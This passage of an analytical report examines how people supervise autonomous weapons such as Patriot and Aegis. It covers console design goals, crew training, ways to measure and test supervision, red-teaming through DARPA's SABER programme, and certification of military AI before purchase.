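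A design requirement of "full" awareness is also too strict, since no commander ever has it. Engineers need something they can measure, such as whether the commander has an image of the target taken by a second sensor within the last five minutes.

### Nine design goals

The goals below follow from the failures in Iraq, the Gulf and elsewhere.

| Condition | Goal | Attack it counters | Main cost | Main support |
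|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Limit target types, area, duration and number of shots | Decoys, spoofing, triggering a shared fault | Misses real targets outside the limits | Long military practice |
| Time | No answer means no attack, if delay is tolerable | Saturation | Lets real threats through when the crew falls behind | Argument |
| Evidence | Show a source that the weapon's own sensors do not control | Spoofing, decoys, false data | Extra sensors, bandwidth and time | Accidents |
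| Evidence | Show uncertainty and the age of data | Exploiting old records, delaying the link | A more crowded screen | Expert advice |
| Evidence | Do not rank targets by how good they look | Pushing a false target to the top of the list | Slower decisions | Experiments |
| Readiness | The person judges before seeing the machine's answer | False classifications | A few seconds per track | Indirect evidence from experiments |
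| Readiness | The person gives a reason for approving | Flooding a rushed approver with plausible targets | More seconds per track | Expert advice |
| Command | An abort works until late in flight | False tracks that the crew discovers after launch | A link to the missile, which an enemy may attack | An accident |
| Command | The weapon's mode is always visible | Provoking an order that the crew misunderstands | Little | An accident |

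### Time: smaller tasks and a safe default

Limits on a weapon's task save the supervisor time, because fewer targets need checking and less can change before impact. According to Boulanin and colleagues, all existing autonomous weapons have such limits. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has tried to write them into an agreement. Its provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026 and a final report.

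The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a stricter limit on targets, restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes it a lawful target, and then return it to civilian use before the strike. A tank has no civilian use to return to, so the supervisor has less to recheck. The restriction appeared in earlier drafts but not in the July 2026 version, and the ICRC wants it back, together with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November governments left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

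The ICRC's restriction would protect civilians much better than it would protect friendly forces, because a friendly jet is also military by nature. It also would not prevent attacks on decoy tanks.

Limiting the area a weapon searches and the time it spends searching reduces the number of civilian objects it could mistake for targets. Suppose that one civilian lorry resembling a missile launcher enters each 10 square kilometres every hour. A drone that searches 50 square kilometres for two hours will meet about ten of these lorries. One that searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour will meet an average of one every two missions. It will also find fewer real launchers, so tight limits work best when the army already has a good idea of where the target is.

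Limiting how many shots a weapon can fire without a person's permission reduces the damage from a shared fault. The 40 launchers in the earlier example could fire all 320 of their missiles at friendly aircraft if an enemy jammed the stop command. If each launcher needed permission after every two shots, they could fire at most 80 missiles before a person had to approve more. But a battery facing a real salvo might use up its allowance in the first minute and have to wait for permission to keep firing.

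The safest default is for the weapon to hold fire unless its supervisor approves the attack, because overloading the supervisor then delays attacks instead of releasing them. This rule makes sense when waiting is tolerable, such as when the target is a parked lorry or a drone an hour away. It makes much less sense for a ballistic missile 90 seconds from a city. Designers will find it hard to decide which targets are too urgent to wait for approval, because an enemy will try to make harmless things look urgent.

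### Evidence: what belongs on the screen

An approver needs at least one source of information that is independent of the weapon's own sensors. The main support for this comes from the 2003 Tornado shootdown and the strike on the school in Minab, since in both cases a second source could have contradicted the error. The screen should also show where each item of information came from and, if an aircraft has not replied to an identification query, any known reason why. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and it is even weaker when one set of codes has not been loaded. Showing this could have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

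Showing operators how uncertain each track is helps them decide which tracks deserve their limited time. Boulanin and colleagues suggest displaying the estimated accuracy of information, perhaps in colour, but their source is a conversation with an expert. For defences against sudden or mass attacks, Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly suggest, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. Both displays could mislead operators, because a well-made false track may get a high confidence score. The age of the data is harder to get wrong, provided the system protects its time stamps.

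Software can also hide uncertainty by compensating for a problem. Cowen and Williams use the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation adds engine power to keep the boat on schedule, so the boat seems to run normally until it suddenly fails. They recommend "graceful degradation", which here means showing the operator that the automation is compensating and how fast the problem is growing. A tracking program that fills gaps in a jammed radar signal with its own predictions should likewise mark those stretches as guesses.

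The strongest experimental evidence concerns lists of options. Sharkey warns that people will tend to accept the top target on a ranked list unless they have enough time and attention to deliberate. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that tested something close to this. Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The software gave them one of four kinds of help: a ranked list of all the options, the top three, the single best choice, or an unranked list with facts such as distances.

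When the software was right, recommendations made people faster and more accurate than facts alone did, and the best-choice version helped most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the unranked list. Wrong recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, presumably because people checked it less. An earlier air-defence study by Crocoll and Coury also found that imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information about the target.

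A designer could still conclude from a peacetime trial that ranking is better. Suppose, using invented figures, that people with a ranked list choose correctly 95% of the time when the software is right and 50% when it is wrong, while people with an unranked list choose correctly 85% of the time in both cases. If the software is right 80% of the time, people choose correctly 86% of the time with the ranked list and 85% with the unranked one. If an enemy's deception lowers the software's accuracy to 60%, the ranked list's figure falls to 77% while the unranked list's stays at 85%. Rovira's participants chose among real enemy units, so the experiment did not test whether they would have attacked a friendly one.

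Parasuraman and colleagues recommend heavily automating the collection and analysis of information, but only moderately automating decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable. They cite THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, which automates much of the decision but leaves a person in control of carrying it out. By their own evidence, that control is weak protection against a wrong attack if the person has seen only the software's recommendation.

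An operator facing 30 tracks still needs to see them in some order. The console could sort them by how soon the operator must decide on each, an order that does not imply the first is a good target. An enemy could exploit this order too, by sending fast decoys that would go to the top of the list.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) says that an interface must let operators see what the system is doing (observability), understand how it will behave (predictability) and change what it does (directability). Governments often ask for interfaces that are "readily understandable", but Puscas warns against reading this as a call for simplicity. Many of the engineers she cites believe that a simple screen merely hides a complex system from its user. Dashboards that show how an AI system reached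 its conclusion can help, but they also add complexity.

Puscas also describes studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", that is, to point it at whatever mattered and let the computer fly the drone. This seems a good model for supervising weapons, because a supervisor who can point a camera at a doubtful target can answer their own questions about it. But an enemy who spoofs the drone's position could make them look at the wrong place.

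### Readiness: judging before seeing the answer

An operator who first sees a track marked as hostile may never form their own opinion. A console could instead show the track's movements, a camera picture and the flight plan, and reveal the computer's classification only after recording the operator's judgement. If the two disagreed, the operator would have to look again.

The evidence for this is indirect. The West Point cadets and the participants in the nine-country survey all answered before they received advice, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much answering first helped.

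The extra step means fewer tracks are decided in time when time is short. In the queue model, a reviewer who takes 20 seconds per track and receives two tracks a minute decides 63% of them within a minute. If recording a judgement adds five seconds to each review, the share drops to 33%. With ten minutes to decide, the reviewer would reach 98% even with the extra five seconds. Judging first is therefore more practical for a slow drone than for a track like the Tornado, where the crew most needed an independent opinion.

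Asking for reasons is meant to stop people from approving out of habit. Cowen and Williams want operators to critique the computer's proposal and work through what-if questions, and they predict this will greatly reduce automation bias. They report no experiment to support this, and both work for a contractor in the field.

The console should probably require the operator to select the piece of evidence that justifies an attack, and reject anything that came from the weapon's own radar. An operator who has no independent evidence would then find that out before firing. If operators could type a justification instead, they would probably be entering stock phrases within a week. Where delay is safe, operators should be able to refuse an attack without giving a reason, but for a crew under missile attack it may be better to require a reason for refusing.

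Operators must also stay alert enough to judge an attack, which is hard for someone who only monitors a reliable machine. Puscas cites a British defence think tank that recommends having operators search for defined objects or explore anomalies. An expert she interviewed said that operators need meaningful tasks. During quiet hours, for example, air defence crews could identify every friendly aircraft that passes. Prompts to check the system's status help less, because a person can answer them without thinking.

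### Command: a late abort and a visible mode

An abort that works after launch gives the crew more time to discover a mistake. Suppose an interceptor flies for 30 seconds and can be aborted until the last five seconds. The crew gains 25 seconds. In the queue model, with 20-second reviews and two tracks arriving a minute, this raises the share of tracks the crew can review in time from 63% to 76%.

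The Army board that investigated the F/A-18 shootdown thought there had been enough evidence to abort after launch, but nobody aborted. A late abort is useful only if the crew keeps checking the target after launch, so the console should keep the track on the screen, highlight any new evidence that it is not a valid target and show how many seconds remain for an abort. Crews may fire more readily if they think they can abort later, so a late abort should not replace a check before launch.

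The time available also depends on the communications link. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a long delay can use up the 25 seconds. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for "timely" deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a weapon that destroyed itself after two hours but did not respond to abort commands before then could comply. A stronger text would require both wherever a link is possible, and a safe default for when the link fails.

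A crew can also give the wrong command because it has misunderstood what the weapon is doing. In 2003 a Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would then fire automatically. Puscas says an interface must show the automation's current mode and limits, and support switching to manual control. For the Patriot crews, it might have been enough to put a warning beside the control saying that returning a launcher to ready would allow it to fire. Making the weapon's behaviour clear to its crew is probably the cheapest of the nine goals to meet.

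### Different rules for different missions

An anti-missile gun and a drone searching a city need different levels of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should normally choose the target, either unaided or from several that a program suggests, which are the top two of Sharkey's five levels of control. Governments could then agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that set the minimum level of control based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

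If planners have already chosen a known military target and mapped its position, the weapon may select it, and a person need only confirm that nothing relevant has changed and then approve the attack. The same level of supervision would be enough on the high seas or in a desert without civilians. If the weapon only defends a site or vehicle against incoming shells and rockets, it may be enough for a person to be able to veto an attack. Loitering, learning in use and swarming make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason to return to the higher levels of supervision. Under this scheme, a weapon that attacks without further human involvement is never acceptable.

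Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Control during planning may be enough for a fixed target, but not for one that the weapon finds later, especially among civilians.

Armed forces already vary control by mission to some extent. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search for targets by itself within a box the operator had drawn. Searching this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that also lets a person pick the target with a laser.

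The exception for defensive weapons is too broad as written. Patriot is a defensive weapon, and in 2003 its crews had a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples are mostly short-range defenses, whereas Patriot can hit targets far into airspace that friendly aircraft use. Amoroso and Tamburrini also say a rule should consider friendly forces, which would be a better basis for the exception than the weapon's purpose. An enemy may try to create the conditions for looser control, for example by making a busy area look empty, so somebody has to check the actual conditions before each mission. Every additional rule also adds a mode that a tired crew can confuse with another.

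### Automation that shifts with workload

Some designers want software to take over tasks when the crew is busy and return them when the crew has time. Parasuraman and colleagues call this adaptive automation if the system decides when to switch, and adaptable automation if the operator does. An adaptive system may switch when a particular event occurs, when the operator's performance drops, when measurements such as heart rate suggest strain, or when a model predicts overload.

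Simulator experiments support having software help supervisors only when they need it. In one, participants supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. When software took over identifying targets only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes, participants noticed more changes than when it helped regardless of performance. Both kinds of help were better than none. In another experiment, military air traffic controllers had a better workload when software suggested descent paths only in heavy traffic than when it did so all the time.

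None of these experiments included an enemy who wanted the switch to happen. An event is the easiest trigger for them to provoke. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when a sudden attack begins, and a feigned attack might activate them too. Decoys or a flood of radio messages could lower an operator's performance, and any heavy attack will raise their heart rate. If the switch also lets the computer decide when to fire, the enemy can choose when supervision ends. Similarly, Kosack and Krüger's *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* argues that human control of software that detects disinformation improves security, because decoys can trigger false alerts.

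The best protection is to let the machine take over only supporting tasks, such as sorting messages or looking up flight plans, and to have a person approve attacks. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly recommend that adaptive systems at first leave decisions with the operator, either by asking permission before shifting a task or by announcing a shift that the operator can override. Announcing the shift is riskier because an overloaded operator may not override it in time.

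They also make an exception for specific responses that protect the crew, which the system could start without permission. In air defence, firing at an incoming missile might count as such a response, and the exception would then cover much of what the crew is there to supervise.

With adaptable automation, the operator rather than the computer decides when to automate a task, but this gives the operator another decision to make at the worst time. A sensible compromise is to let the crew decide before the mission which tasks the computer may take over and when. Pilots can do this with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopters that has passed flight tests.

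### Redesigning an air-defence console

A battery may have to defend a city and an air base against ballistic missiles, aircraft and slow drones while friendly jets come and go. A redesigned console could apply different rules to each group.

| | Ballistic missiles | Aircraft, and missiles that fly like them | Slow drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody answers | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire |
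| Limits | A closed zone, and eight shots before a person must renew permission | One target per approval | One target per approval |
| Second source | A radar at another site, if time allows | Flight plans, return corridors or a neighbouring radar | A camera |
| Operator judges first | No | Yes | Yes |
| After launch | Abort until late in flight | Abort until late in flight | Abort until late in flight |

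The Tornado would have had a better chance of surviving with this console. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and because those missiles can fly much like aircraft, the battery would have held fire until somebody approved the attack. The crew would have seen that the battery had no second source of information and had not loaded one set of identification codes. They might still have fired, but they would have known how little evidence they had.

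The F/A-18 is a harder case because, by Hawley's account, the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The redesigned battery would also have fired at this false target automatically. The main protection would have been keeping friendly jets out of the closed zone. Designers could also program the interceptor's seeker to ignore anything far slower than a ballistic missile, although the interceptor might then miss some real missiles.

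The goals begin to conflict over staffing. Suppose two tracks arrive every minute. One in four is an aircraft that needs a decision within a minute, and the rest are drones that allow ten minutes. A single operator who takes tracks in order of arrival, and records a judgement before seeing the computer's, reaches only 33% of the aircraft in time. If one operator handles aircraft and another handles drones, the first reaches 85% of the aircraft in time and the second reaches almost all the drones. But the battery then needs twice as many operators, and both will have little to do on most nights. An enemy that can make its decoys look like aircraft can also overload the aircraft operator. If two tracks that look like aircraft arrive every minute, the share of aircraft reached in time falls back to 33%.

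Separate rules make the computer's classification more important, because it determines which rules apply. An enemy who makes a friendly jet look like a ballistic missile moves it into the only group that the battery attacks without an answer from the supervisor. The console should therefore treat a track as a ballistic missile only if its height, speed and path all fit, and apply the stricter rules in case of doubt. This delays the response whenever a real missile looks unusual. Jet-powered drones do not fit neatly into any group, and the console should probably apply the rules for aircraft to them.

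The hardest conflict arises with anti-radiation missiles. A console might refuse to launch at a suspected one unless a second source confirms it, even when no second source is available. If nine out of ten such alarms are friendly aircraft, this rule protects nine aircraft for every real missile it lets through. The ratio reverses in a war where nine out of ten are real missiles, and the crew is exposed to nine missiles for every aircraft protected. No setting suits both cases, so a commander has to choose one and change it as the threat changes. The enemy can influence that choice by firing a few real missiles first and waiting for the crew to relax the rule.

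## How should crews be trained, and supervision tested against an opponent?

A console that warns operators about missing identification codes helps only if they understand what the warning means. An operator who has only memorised the steps for launching a missile would see another message on a crowded screen. Good design therefore fails with a crew that doesn't understand the warnings, and an army can find out whether its crews do only by testing them and the machine together against an opponent trying to defeat both.

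### Hawley's three requirements

After more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, Hawley names three requirements for using them safely. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, crews need expertise built on hard cases, and developers have to keep improving the system together with its users.

Crews need more than a general warning that the system can be wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend teaching them how reliable the automation is, why it fails and in which situations. A crew might then trust the computer's label for an object falling from the edge of space, but double-check the label for anything descending towards a friendly airfield. To give crews this knowledge, developers must test the system past its limits and report honestly what they find. Hawley and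 colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators can always adjust their trust in this way. An enemy makes it even harder by looking for failures the developers missed.

The Army's clearest failure in 2003 was its Patriot crews' lack of expertise. Its board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Rote drills suit jobs with fixed steps, such as setting up a launcher. But in an air battle, according to Hawley and colleagues, an operator can perform each task correctly and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole.

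The Defense Science Board wanted confusing exercises with "unbriefed surprises". The surprises need to vary, because crews who face the false ballistic missile of 2003 in every exercise will learn to recognise that particular false missile. Scenario writers should also use other problems of this kind, such as failed data links, faulty transponders and friendly helicopters that fly like drones. Hawley and colleagues warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who start to act on what they know of the script. Trainees also need an expert to explain afterwards why a decision was right or wrong, because a lucky guess can produce the same result as sound judgement.

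Automation makes the job harder to learn. Beginners on a manual system can start with simple tasks and work up, but on an automated one the computer does those already. It may also filter out the details that would teach them what a normal track looks like. Hawley and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment. This seems worth trying, since a simulator could easily hide the computer's classifications for the first few weeks.

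The third requirement is to avoid what Hawley calls the "irreversible waterfall", in which the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements, builds the system and leaves most of the testing until the design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to change it. Hawley wants expert operators to try prototypes much earlier, because there are few firm rules for dividing work between people and machines. Modern software is easier to revise, but an update can also change how the system fails. A crew that has spent months learning the old version's weaknesses may trust the new one where it is unreliable, so each update should come with an explanation of what changed and some practice.

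### What the Army changed after 2003

In Hawley's view, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors began teaching operators to check how the system had classified a track.

Training did not become much longer, though. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues estimated that an officer with no Patriot experience could qualify to control engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted assistant after about nine. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months for the same system, and American air traffic controllers who handle planes between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues cite research that entry-level expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. Eight months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,400 hours, and trainees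 spend only part of that practising.

These comparisons don't prove that longer training would have saved the aircraft. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that Israel or the air traffic controllers have found the right length, and the 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb from other fields. But the US Army is unlikely to have found a way to teach the job properly in under a third of the time.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. The Army already has a model for solving the second problem in its helicopter pilots, many of whom are warrant officers who keep flying throughout their careers while other officers move on to staff jobs and command. Hawley and colleagues argue that air defence operators need similar professional development. A separate career track would give the Army less flexibility in filling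 other posts, but without one it will keep paying to train people who leave just as they become useful.

The best later evidence comes from *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), which used interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers to find out what most endangers a mission. The soldiers ranked eight problems, with 8 as the worst. They rated an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most dangerous, with an average of 6.9, and automation bias as the second least dangerous, with 3.0. Most said the Army had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's answer.

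That suggests soldiers had learned the lesson of 2003, but it is weak evidence that their behaviour changed, because people are poor judges of their own biases. The warrant officers, who tended to know the system best, worried about automation bias more than the others did. Automation bias is also connected to limited knowledge of the system, because an operator who does not know how a fault affects the radar has no particular reason to doubt what it shows. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often while deployed.

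Vigilance is even harder to teach at home. Patriot crews on deployment may watch their screens for 12 to 24 hours, but rarely do so in training. An army could run a few exercises in which nothing happens for a day and a half, though commanders will be reluctant to pay for them.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Training is only part of how an organisation shapes its crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compares how two American services used similar weapons, Patriot and Aegis. Both can find, identify and fire at a target by themselves unless a person halts the attack.

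| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors make the main decisions |
| Identifying a track | The computer can do it alone | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system and react quickly | Equipment may be faulty, and the watch team is responsible |
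| Best-known failure | Crews trusted false tracks in 2003 | The USS Vincennes crew misread accurate data in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's approach is biased towards trusting the machine and the Navy's towards trusting people, and that neither prevents every accident. This seems right, and it is a useful warning to armies that hope to prevent accidents by telling crews to be sceptical. But the comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers only a handful of accidents and does not count how often each system faced a doubtful track.

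The weapons also differ more than the study suggests. An Aegis crew can automate some steps, such as querying a track's IFF, and keep others manual, whereas Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Any advantage the Navy has may come partly from the weapon's design or from having more people on watch.

The Navy's scepticism also had limits. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to get other aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who followed this advice would act as if the equipment were working, despite the warning that it might not be. About a month after the study appeared, the USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets while its IFF was failing.

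After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how its crews make decisions. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that Aegis training should teach people to adapt to unfamiliar situations and should train whole teams as well as individuals. The Gettysburg crew's lack of joint training suggests that such lessons fade unless each new crew practises them.

### Can a combat unit become a high-reliability organisation?

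Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. An air traffic manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

Weick and Sutcliffe describe five habits these organisations share. They study near misses as signs that something is wrong, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to what happens on the front line. They also train people to recover from errors and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

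Military units can be high-reliability organisations despite rank and dangerous weapons, since submarines and carriers have both. Lack of practice is a bigger obstacle. Air traffic controllers do their real job all day and quickly see the results, whereas a Patriot crew may never face an enemy missile. Facing an enemy is also a different kind of work. A flight deck crew must cope with weather, fatigue and broken equipment, but usually not with somebody who studies its routines to cause a collision. Hawley judged that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

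The Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier. Carrier flight decks are a standard example of high reliability, but working alongside one did not make the Gettysburg's own watch team reliable. The theory also has a weakness as a guide to reform. It is based on how organisations with good records behave, which doesn't prove that other organisations would achieve the same record by copying them.

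Combat units could still adopt some of the habits with little effort. They could investigate every track the computer misclassified, whether or not anybody fired, and let any crew member call a halt when delay is safe. An enemy might fake such a call over the radio, so calls from outside the control room would need authentication.

### Measuring how well a crew supervises

Most Patriot evaluations measure outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided firing on friendly forces. But a crew that lets the computer run unsupervised will also get good outcomes in any exercise where the computer is right. Drzymala and colleagues recommend adding standard measures of supervision itself.

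Two rates are basic. The hit rate is the share of wrong attacks that the crew stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right attacks that it stops by mistake. Neither means much alone, because a crew that refuses every attack has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, combines them in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

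The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. A crew that stops 90% of wrong attacks and 10% of right ones therefore has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. A crew that cannot tell wrong attacks from right ones has a d′ of 0.

| Invented crew | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped | d′ |
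|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Very cautious | 99% | 41% | 2.55 |
| Slow to intervene | 50% | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| Rubber stamp | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Balanced crew facing good decoys | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |

The first three crews are about equally good at telling wrong attacks from right ones (their d′ is similar), but they differ in how much doubt they need before they stop one. Separating these two traits helps to diagnose what an enemy has done. Good decoys make wrong attacks look right, so d′ falls, and the crew needs better evidence. A week of provoked false alarms might instead turn a balanced crew into a very cautious one. Its d′ would hardly change, but it would hold fire on 41% of real threats. Giving that crew another sensor might help less than explaining what caused the alarms.

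The formula assumes that the crew's doubts about right and wrong attacks follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It also leaves out speed and the harm done by each kind of mistake, so testers should report the two rates alongside it.

### Planting errors

To measure a hit rate, testers need attacks that they know are wrong. They can plant these in an exercise, for example by making the computer label a simulated airliner as a bomber, and record what the crew does. Similarly, X-ray machines in airport security occasionally add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag.

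For each planted error, testers should record whether the crew had time to look at the track, whether it opened a second source, whether anyone voiced a doubt, and whether the stop command reached the weapon. Two crews that each miss 40% of the errors may need different help. If one never opened the second source and the other opened it but deferred to the computer, a new camera is unlikely to help either.

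Tests should also cover the whole team, because a more accurate program can leave more errors uncorrected if the crew trusts it too much. Suppose one program mislabels 5% of tracks and its crew catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving 1% of tracks wrong. A newer program mislabels only 2%, but its crew has come to trust it and catches just 20% of the mistakes, leaving 1.6% wrong. The newer program would still score better in a test of the software alone. The team tested should include headquarters and neighbouring units, since the order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown came from outside the battery that fired.

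To be realistic, planted errors have to be much rarer than the wrong advice in the West Point experiment, but rare errors make tests very long. If the computer is wrong about one track in 500 and a crew handles 500 tracks per shift, testers get one error per shift.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a crew catches all 300 errors planted in a test. A crew that misses 1% of errors would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of a perfect score, so testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is three divided by the number of trials, which is about 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

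At one error per shift, 300 trials would take one crew 300 shifts. Testers could spread the trials across several crews, but the result would then be an average, which could hide a bad crew.

The trials must also be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and a crew's success depends almost entirely on the scenario, the testers have learned about ten situations, not 300. A perfect score would then still allow a miss rate as high as about 26%. If each scenario is used no more than three times with the same trainees, as advised, a single crew would need 100 scenarios for 300 runs.

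Adding more tests under the same conditions doesn't show how a system will perform under different ones. Developers trained Maven, the American targeting software, to recognise objects mainly using images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group), it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until developers added satellite images from there.

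Accidents occur in all sorts of conditions, but an enemy can choose the ones in which a crew performs worst. Suppose a crew misses 1% of wrong attacks in the conditions that testers tried, which make up 95% of its work, and 60% in the rest. If errors occur at random, the crew will miss about 4% overall. If an enemy causes them only in the untested conditions, the crew will miss 60%, even though the test was accurate for the conditions it covered.

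### Testing with a red team

A red team plays the enemy and looks for conditions the testers did not think of. To test supervision, it must be free to attack sensors, communication links and the crew. It might jam the radio just as the crew needs to abort, use decoys that resemble friendly aircraft, or spend three days causing false alarms before the real attack. Simulated weapons and an umpire who can halt the exercise keep this safe.

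A red team that defeats the crew has found a real weakness, but one that fails may only have lacked time or imagination. The 300-trial calculation no longer applies, because the red team learns from each attempt and the trials are therefore not independent. The time, money and inside knowledge it needed to defeat the crew are a more useful result. A red team from the same service may also share the crew's assumptions, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

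DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding a red team of this kind through its SABER programme. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that no well-developed capability exists for testing AI-enabled battlefield systems in this way. Most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where the attacker controlled the data. The risks in the field "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*.

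In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian describes a two-year plan for a red team. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on self-driving ground vehicles, with four exercises, and then does the same with drones. Bastian wants it to attack everything from the surroundings and sensors to data links, because most testing has focused only on the AI model.

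DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team's score depends on how far the team degrades both the system and the decisions of a human on the loop. The score also accounts for the computing power the team uses. In some tests the team will know everything about its target, and in others very little.

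The programme still leaves gaps. It excludes cyberattacks on the defenders' command posts, so it will not fully test whether a stop command gets through. It covers software that recognises and classifies things, but not large language models like the one that American forces used with Maven in Iran. The red team will share its findings with the defenders, but improving their defences is outside the programme's scope. Bastian's examples of the vehicles' tasks are carrying supplies and evacuating casualties, which are quite different from the work of an air defence crew with a minute to decide.

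SABER is under way. DARPA awarded BAE Systems about $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so the work will probably continue into 2028. No results are public, and many may never be, because the exercises require secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

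### Certification before purchase

Testing has less influence once an army has bought a system and come to depend on it. In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require military AI systems to meet standards, including for robustness, human oversight and explainability, before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing gaps in its training data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures and the uses for which it was not certified.

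A card like this could give crews much of what Hawley and colleagues say they need to know about when to doubt a machine. It would also be useful to an enemy who stole it. The Pentagon would have to keep parts of it secret but still show them to operators, who can't use a list of failures to stop a wrong attack if only the purchasing office can read it.

Certification before a contract cannot show that supervision works, because there may be no finished product or trained crew yet. It could also reinforce the "waterfall" model of sequential development if officials treated the certificate as final. It would be sensible to certify the software first, then test it with ordinary crews and a red team before fielding, and repeat that test after any update that changes how the system classifies targets. Frequent updates would make this expensive, so the Pentagon would need a shorter test for minor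 changes.

ARI's proposal is a recommendation and does not name a bill. It conflicts with the Pentagon's current priorities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", but a test with real crews and a determined red team takes months.

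## Should weapons be supervised better, given more autonomy or banned?

A government that can't wait months to test its crews realistically must still decide how far to rely on them. It could invest in better supervision, rely on limits that a commander sets before launch, or ban the arrangements in which people supervise worst. Current rules include some of each, but most would allow a crew to approve every target its computer proposes.

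### What American policy asks of a crew

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to build weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. This requirement covers the weapon's design, so a console with a working "reject" button can satisfy it even if nobody ever presses the button.

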